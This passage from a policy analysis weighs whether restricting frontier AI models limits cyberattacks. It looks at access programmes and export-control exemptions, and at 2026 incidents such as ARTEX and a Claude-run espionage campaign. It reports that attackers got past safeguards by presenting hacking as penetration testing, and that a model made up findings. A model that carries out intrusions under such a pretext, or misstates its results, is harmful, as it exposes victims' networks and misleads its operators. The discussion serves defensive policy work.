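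On the public evidence, the order did not meet premise 5. Every defender lost both models for at least two weeks, while attackers could get the disputed ability from other models, one of them Chinese. Proof that a hostile service was using Mythos would change this verdict, but officials have not published any.

### Allied states and access that can end overnight

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, treat the June order as a warning to every country without a frontier developer. They argue that frontier models are becoming useful in national cyber defence, but that the government of the producing country can withdraw them by letter, without notice and usually without any contractual remedy for customers. Attackers can keep using open-weight models or misuse ordinary accounts, so a country may be "denied the frontier for defence while facing near-frontier capability in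 offence".

They compare this with satellite navigation. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe, though allied with Washington, built Galileo because it could not fully rely on American assurances.

A country would find it much harder to build its own frontier model. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, and a single frontier training cluster needs 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski instead recommend using at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and keeping an open-weight model as a fallback. They say governments should store the weights at home, own enough hardware to run them, and regularly practise switching over. They estimate that the hardware would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. They also want allies to negotiate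 published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, and exemptions agreed before a crisis.

Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that their paper generalises from one episode. They also concede that basic failings such as unpatched systems still account for most successful intrusions, so a poor country would gain more today by fixing those. Their fallback became considerably better when GLM-5.3's weights were released in late August 2026, since an ally can now keep a model close to Mythos Preview on its own machines. But the ally cannot count on getting the next such model, because China could restrict its companies' future releases, and Washington was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models in July 2026.

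### Saxe's case for monitored access

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026), the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that almost everyone should be able to use the best closed-weight models, with developers watching for abuse.

1. The same capability helps attackers and defenders, so the outcome depends on who adopts it, how, and how fast. Few people dispute this. Carlini and colleagues, who explained the decision to withhold Mythos Preview, also expected defenders to benefit more in the long run.

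2. Defenders have more people and more chips, and they can check software before releasing it. This is true of defenders as a group. A rural hospital cannot borrow Google's chips, although it benefits when Google fixes its browser.

3. Defenders will adopt AI quickly because they are already losing, whereas skilled attackers can get into any organisation without it. Saxe notes that AI help with deceiving people has been available for years and has not transformed attackers' operations. This is his weakest premise. He also lists the weaknesses that let attackers into most networks, including out-of-date software and missing multi-factor authentication. Defenders had a strong motive to fix those too, and many have not.

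4. Attackers already have open-weight models only a few months behind, and can remove their safeguards. When Saxe wrote this on 1 July, the best open-weight model scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 made the premise much stronger two months later.

5. Attackers will mostly avoid closed-weight models, because developers monitor them and block abuse. Some clearly do not: the state-sponsored hackers who used Anthropic's coding tool in 2025 had some successes before the company stopped them.

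Saxe also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models, mainly because he fears dependence on Chinese ones. Monitoring offers no protection for open-weight models, so this proposal needs a separate justification.

The most serious objection to broad access is that defenders need time to adopt a tool, while an attacker may need only one success. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) explain in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that an attacker can fail repeatedly and still profit if attempts are cheap. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British estimate of about £65 for a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company. At an assumed success rate of one in a hundred, each break-in would cost about £6,500. Even if 90% of organisations had adopted good AI defences, an attacker who tried 1,000 at random would find about 100 without them.

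This weakens Saxe's second and third premises, because an attacker can ignore the well-defended majority. But it does not mean that developers should keep defenders out. Suppose a hospital needs 12 months to learn to use a new model well, and attackers get an open-weight equivalent after six.

- If the developer releases the model to everyone and attackers can use it freely, the hospital faces them unprepared for 12 months.
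- If the developer excludes the hospital until the open-weight model appears, the hospital is still unprepared for 12 months, though the danger starts six months later.
- If the developer admits the hospital at once and keeps attackers out, the hospital is unprepared for only six months.

Saxe expects monitoring to produce the third result without much vetting, while his critics fear the first. They therefore disagree about how well monitoring works. Past jailbreaks and resold accounts suggest that it works better against opportunists than against organised groups. Slow adoption is a reason to admit defenders early.

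Experts have not settled whether attackers or defenders gain more in the meantime. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) expect attackers to benefit in the short term, with possible gains for defenders later. In July, technology companies argued for open-weight models, partly on the grounds that they would help defenders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that broad access was "at least as likely" to help attackers more (Fortune, 2026). Zhuo and colleagues think access controls fail once models spread, but they would still confine AI agents with the strongest offensive capabilities to audited test environments and use what those agents learn to train defensive ones.

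### Verified access and the export exemptions

Verified-access programmes and the exemptions for intrusion software are both attempts to keep restrictions meant for others from blocking defenders. The comparison is not exact, because the exemptions cover sending tools and know-how to someone, while the programmes cover using a model.

| | Verified access in late 2026 | Exemptions for intrusion software |
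|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies? | People and organisations that pass checks; Anthropic admits only organisations to its tiers for exploit work | Anyone exchanging know-how to fix a flaw or respond to an incident; the American exception also covers tools for most private recipients |
| Who decides? | The developer | The exporter, whom the government may check later |
| How fast? | Anthropic aims for two days in its lowest tier and two weeks in the next; OpenAI promises no date | At once, with no application |
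| Can a refusal be appealed? | Not at OpenAI, according to its August rules | There is no application to refuse; an exporter outside the exemption can apply for a licence |
| Are foreigners covered? | Yes, where the developer offers its service, unless a government intervenes | Yes, with limits for embargoed countries and some governments |

OpenAI offers applicants no appeal, which is a serious defect. Its support staff cannot override or explain a decision, so an honest applicant may not know what to correct. By September, OpenAI had at least given approved individuals a page where they could check their eligibility.

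The exporter's freedom also carries a legal risk, because a company that misreads the exemption has broken the law. Fear of such mistakes had already discouraged research in 2015. By contrast, an applicant whom OpenAI turns down loses access but does not risk prosecution.

### A volunteer maintainer in Brazil

Suppose a volunteer in Brazil maintains a small library for decoding images. She suspects that a malformed file can make the library overwrite memory, and she needs to know whether an attacker could use this to take over a computer.

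An American researcher could, without a licence, send her a description of the flaw, a working exploit and an explanation on the same day, for the same reasons as with the Chinese router maker. The American exception would normally also cover the tool that built the exploit, because she is a private recipient and Brazil is not in the restricted country groups. A European researcher could send the explanation under the Wassenaar exemption but might need a licence for the tool.

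To use Mythos herself, she would apply for Anthropic's Defense Access and could expect a decision in about two days. The model could then help her confirm the flaw but not develop an exploit, because Red Team Access is closed to individuals.

At OpenAI she would also need a physical security key, because individual members without one revert to ordinary access (Mitchell, 2026, *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access*). She could not appeal if OpenAI turned her down, and even if it approved her for Daybreak Blue, the model would probably still refuse to build the exploit.

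She might do better to ask a verified testing firm to run the model on her library and send her the result. OpenAI permits work on systems whose owner has authorised it, and the export exemptions cover what the firm would send back. She could also rent GLM-5.3 by the token with far less paperwork, but so could an attacker who suspected the same flaw.

### What could carry over

Public definitions would be the easiest part of the Wassenaar exemption to adopt. Developers could publish what they mean by vulnerability disclosure and incident response, and commit to admitting people who do that work. A classifier still could not recognise these people from their requests alone, as Hugging Face found. But a developer could register likely incident responders in advance and let them declare an emergency, with staff reviewing the records afterwards. Governments kept a similar right to check exporters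 who rely on the exemption, and a developer that stores its customers' requests has much better evidence than they do.

The test of who is responsible for a repair could also help volunteers. Without setting up a company, a maintainer could prove control of a project by adding a code from the AI developer to the project's official repository. An attacker could copy the project and pass the same test on the copy, so the AI developer would have to confirm that the repository is the official one.

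AI developers could not copy export controls in letting people decide for themselves whether they qualify for an exemption. An exporter is a known company or person who usually knows the recipient and can be prosecuted for lying, whereas a developer often knows only an account. But a developer can cut off a dishonest user, while nobody can recall a tool already sent abroad. Developers should therefore be able to admit people on weaker evidence than a licensing officer would want, at least for work short of building exploits.

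Exemptions granted by a developer would also be less legally stable than the BIS exception. BIS has to amend a published regulation to remove its exception, whereas a developer can change its terms whenever it likes. Nor can a developer promise continued access if its government orders otherwise. In June 2026, the Brazilian volunteer would have lost access to Mythos however thoroughly Anthropic had checked her. This is why Woodward and Rogoyski want governments as well as companies to agree on exemptions in advance.

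### The missing figures

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many people apply for verified access, how many are refused, or how long applicants actually wait. Anthropic's figures of two days and two weeks are targets. A reply in *Cyber authentication failure*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's guidance that most people finish the identity check in a few minutes, but the decision on access comes later.

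The older controls are only slightly better documented, with a BIS forecast of the number of applications and one year of EU figures on refusals. People who use an exemption don't apply for a licence, so they don't appear in licence statistics. Developers could document their own controls better with little extra work, since every application already passes through their systems. Figures on refusals and waiting times by country and type of applicant would show whether volunteers and foreigners fare worse than large American companies.

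## What attackers have done so far

If restricting access to models contains offensive cyber capability, the effect should eventually show in what attackers do. Several hundred reports of attacks involving AI had been published by the end of 2026, but most don't name the model, so it is hard to tell whether a restriction worked.

### What a report would have to show

The most important details of an attack are which model the attackers used and how they got it. An attack run through a stolen Mythos account would show that a restriction had failed, while one run on a downloaded model would show that the attackers had a substitute for the restricted model, at least for that job.

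Investigators would also need to know whether a weaker model would have been enough. They could test this by rebuilding the victim's network and repeating the attack with an older model in the same harness, but this would be expensive, and victims have little reason to pay for it.

It is even harder to establish what the attackers would have achieved without AI. A group that uses AI to go from breaking into two companies a month to ten has gained much more than a group that automates the same two break-ins and only saves on staff.

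The public dataset *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 attacks since January 2023 in which attackers used AI or plausibly did. It classes AI use as confirmed in 146 of them, and the reports name a model in only 119. AI carried out at least part of the attack itself, rather than only assisting a person, in 13 of the 80 attacks from 2025 and 79 of the 177 from 2026. These counts come from published reports, so some of the increase may reflect greater interest in the subject.

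The named models are probably not a fair sample either, with open-weight models undercounted. Anthropic and OpenAI keep records of most requests, so they can report that an attacker used their models. Nobody keeps such records for an open-weight model running on an attacker's own machine, so investigators learn about it only if the attacker leaves evidence.

Restrictions that work leave even less evidence. If a criminal asks Fable 5 for an exploit, gets nothing and gives up, there is no attack to report. A list of attacks is therefore much more likely to reveal restrictions that failed than restrictions that worked.

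### The espionage campaign run through Claude

The best-documented case involves a closed-weight model. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group and disclosed it that November.

The operators built a harness around Anthropic's coding tool and told the model it was doing defensive security testing, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Claude then scanned the targets, found and exploited flaws, collected credentials, moved through the networks, sorted the stolen data and documented its own activity. It did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and people stepped in at only a few decision points. The group broke into a small number of its targets.

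The percentage measures Claude's share of the work, not how much more the group achieved than it would have with human staff, which a state could have supplied. Independent analysts found the tools unsophisticated and mostly open source, and thought the novelty lay in the coordination and the volume. Claude also exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so the operators had to check them.

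The campaign is good evidence that monitoring is useful. Anthropic could see the campaign because every request passed through its servers, and it could ban the accounts. If the group had been running an open-weight model, only the victims could have noticed.

The campaign is also evidence against relying on monitoring. The safeguards failed because the attackers lied about their purpose, and they broke into several organisations before Anthropic stopped them. Banned attackers keep their harness and can connect it to another model. We also can't tell from one detected campaign how many others Anthropic missed.

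The attackers used an ordinary commercial product months before Mythos Preview existed, so the case does not test the stricter restrictions of 2026. But it suggests that substitutes can arrive quickly. By June 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well on AISI's simulated company network as Claude Opus 4.5, released two months after Anthropic detected the campaign. A group planning the same operation now could probably run it on a model that no provider monitors.

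### Open-source agents and Chinese models

In August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. "Open-source" describes the agents' software, which can send requests to a closed-weight model as easily as to a downloaded one. Axios did not name any model, so its report does not establish whether the attack used an open-weight one. The attackers could not have downloaded GLM-5.3, because Z.ai published its weights about two weeks after the finding.

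ARTEX was the harness behind many of the attacks that autumn. Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer, released it in the summer of 2026 as a penetration testing tool. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents turn it into commands and run them. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that it works with any model, including Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi.

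Li removed the code from GitHub in October and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it. By then other people had copies of the harness, which Li could not recall, just as Z.ai could not recall its weights. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet between June and late November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

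Analysts know which models the attackers used only because they could look inside those exposed panels. ARTEX originally left its panel open to the internet by default, and many operators never closed it. The FBI's alert of 13 November says that Chinese models, especially the DeepSeek Flash family, were the most common in the installations that attackers controlled. It attributes this to their reasonable ability, low cost, and "lack of observable guardrails" when the user presents the work as penetration testing. The operators of the 2025 campaign had described their work to Claude in a similar way.

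This is the best available evidence about which models attackers choose, but it comes from careless attackers. It would not include an intelligence service that secures its control panel. Attackers who use a Chinese model also may not be running it on their own hardware. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights but also sells access by the token, and it could monitor customers who use that service. American rules on American models would not affect those customers.

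Most of the attackers the FBI observed seem to have preferred cheaper models such as DeepSeek Flash, even though from late August they could have downloaded GLM-5.3, which comes close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Price matters a great deal to attackers looking for any badly defended company, because they try many targets and don't need every attempt to work. On AISI's simulated network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Opus 4.6 but cost about a seventieth as much per attempt.

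The security company Wiz tracked one operator who attacked more than a dozen organisations between late October and mid-November. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes agents that tried stolen credentials, public sign-up pages and unprotected storage at the same time. In one successful attack, the agents used a stolen login to a company's private code to reach its automated build system, and then the passwords and keys kept there. The agents were easy to spot because they labelled their work with words such as "pentest" and "recon". None of the techniques described required the kind of exploit that only Mythos could write in April.

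ARTEX users took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, according to the FBI text reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026). Attackers also compromised a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise and tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to Chinese state-backed hackers, while financially motivated criminals attacked the Korean firms. McCarthy and Ramati warn against treating ARTEX attacks as a single campaign, because many unrelated people use the tool.

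Some intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours, and the FBI says that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex operations. In June, security consultant Jason Baker had told Axios that many of the AI-written exploits and malware in circulation weren't very good, and that attackers' skill in using AI at scale lagged behind their ambitions. The free harness seems to have supplied much of that skill within a few months. Withholding Mythos made little difference to attackers like these, because they needed a convenient tool, not a stronger model.

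### Black October

In late October people began calling a rush of disclosures of critical software flaws "Black October". Defenders made most of these disclosures. The best known was PHP2Shell, Wiz's name for the PHP flaws it had found with the help of AI. *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026) reports that PHP runs about 70% of websites and that every version from the past decade had at least one of the flaws. PHP's developers released a patch on 21 October, the day Wiz published.

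A disclosure like this is not an attack, although it opens a patch gap. Defenders found very serious flaws, as supporters of restriction had hoped, but Wiz found them using models outside the restricted programmes.

Wiz also used the name for something different, a series of break-ins at companies that provide tools and computing to AI developers. *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) lists nine companies that disclosed incidents that month, including Fireworks AI, Railway and Warp. By 23 November, Wiz had counted twenty more related incidents.

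The intruders often wanted access to AI models. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that hackers were stealing the tokens that identify a paying customer to an AI service. Amazon found that groups with links to China were using stolen keys to run AI that searched for more keys. Restricting who may open an account does not stop attackers from using other people's accounts.

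Still, these thefts are weaker evidence against restriction than they look, because most stolen keys give access only to a model with its safeguards on. The thieves seem mainly to have wanted free computing. Amazon's description does not identify the models, so some of the keys may have been for company-hosted open-weight models. No one has publicly tied any of these incidents to an account with access to Mythos.

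On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It blamed free attack harnesses combined with either cheap, capable open models or illegal resellers of access (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC did not say how many attacks relied on each source, which matters because developers can act only against the resellers.

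### Attacks with no identified model

The European Commission detected an attack on 22 October and later called it an "AI-generated cyber campaign". The attack reportedly disrupted its personnel systems, including payroll and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days. According to *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026), Politico reported that the EU's incident-response team had identified the tool as ARTEX, but the Commission itself did not name it. ARTEX can run on almost any model, so even if Politico is right, we can't tell whether the attackers used an open-weight model or a closed one.

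Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, and ARTEX had been involved in attacks on Japanese financial institutions.

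An increase that large is unlikely to be chance, but the figures do not show how much of it AI caused. When attackers break into one supplier, many of its customers may each have to file a report. Companies that read about attacks on their competitors also check their own systems and find old intrusions. To estimate AI's contribution, somebody would have to identify the reports with signs of automated agents. The regulator's totals do not include which models were involved.

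On 5 December the FBI widened its warning from ARTEX to AI attack tools in general. It said that attackers had used them since at least October against governments, police forces and critical infrastructure around the world. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, notes that the FBI listed 102 internet addresses linked to the activity but named no victims. The FBI also gave no count of incidents. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. The warning is good evidence that the problem is widespread, but it provides almost no evidence about whether restricting frontier models affects it.

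Microsoft 365, several American banks and the US air traffic system all had outages in mid-November, within days of the FBI's first alert. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence connecting any of them to the tool.

### The Binance theft

In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI had blamed North Korea. According to Futurism, Binance's own investigation found that the attackers had prepared for months, holding sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

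People disagree about how much the attack depended on AI. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the only new element was the hijacked AI tool, which belonged to Binance, and that the other steps needed no AI. That seems the better reading of Binance's account, since North Korean hackers were robbing exchanges and using fake job interviews well before AI agents existed.

If Segal is right, restricting who may use a frontier model would not have helped much. Binance was the customer, and it could have passed any identity check. The attackers needed control of a tool that Binance had already connected to its systems, so limiting what that tool could do would have been more relevant than restricting access to the model. This conclusion could change if investigators find that the attackers also used a model of their own, but nobody has publicly identified one.

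### Lambert's second thoughts

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, was among the most prominent sceptics of the fears about open-weight models. In April he pointed out there that similar alarms over OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023 had faded. Even then, he accepted that cybersecurity might be different, because the world's software was already known to be vulnerable.

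In the autumn he went further. GLM-5.3, which was roughly at the level of Mythos Preview, had been available for over a month, and he could see little public sign of harm. He concluded that if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought there would have been more attacks, but that existing trends would have sped up without a sudden change in the danger.

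Black October followed. On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), Lambert wrote that he largely stood by this view but was "nervous about it". He conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for a forced and expensive change in how companies maintain software, and that he should have given more credit to people who had predicted instability but not catastrophe. He still expected people to muddle through, and he took reports of overworked incident responders as a sign that the system was coping.

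He also argued that a working exploit is only one step towards harm. Epoch AI's attack on Firefox, for example, still needed victims to visit a malicious page.

Lambert's inference from September back to April doesn't account for the flaws that Mozilla and Glasswing's other partners fixed in the nearly five months before anyone could download GLM-5.3. If the weights of Mythos Preview had been public from the start, attackers would have had the same ability against software that nobody had yet repaired. The quiet month after GLM-5.3's release may therefore be partly a result of the restriction that he thought unnecessary. A month is also a short time for attackers to build an operation around a new model.

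However, the wave of attacks that followed does not vindicate the people he was criticising. They had feared a flood of new exploits from a model like Mythos, but the attacks were fairly crude, and many used cheap models that nobody had proposed to restrict in April.

### The NCSC's judgement

The NCSC's account of the autumn is closer to Lambert's original position than to his nervousness. The agency found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Earlier that month its chief executive, Richard Horne, had said the risk was growing because attackers could now find long-tolerated weaknesses at scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Officials had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. This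 fits the later report of a marked rise in attacks if most of the extra attacks used forgotten keys and exposed services.

The judgement implies that restricting the best models would have prevented few of these attacks, even if AI contributed a lot to them. The NCSC also credited the new harnesses with "an uplift in capability", because they work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run. A forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. If a company with 10,000 keys leaves just one exposed, attackers are now much more likely to find it.

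These attacks can be prevented, but organisations may not prevent them. They had known about the weaknesses for years and left them in place. The attacks are noisy, which should help defenders catch them, though the NCSC warned that future harnesses may be stealthier.

The attackers in its assessment also mostly had cheap models, and the strongest models can do more. On 1 December, a week after that report, the NCSC said that two AI models had completed AISI's hardest simulated attack, which contained no planted flaw. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the NCSC as calling this "a significant step up in cyber capability". If open-weight models match that result within several months, as they have matched earlier ones, attackers in 2027 may be able to get into networks whose owners have followed the usual advice. The first sign would be incident reports of automated agents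 using previously unknown flaws, and the reports from autumn 2026 describe hardly any such cases.
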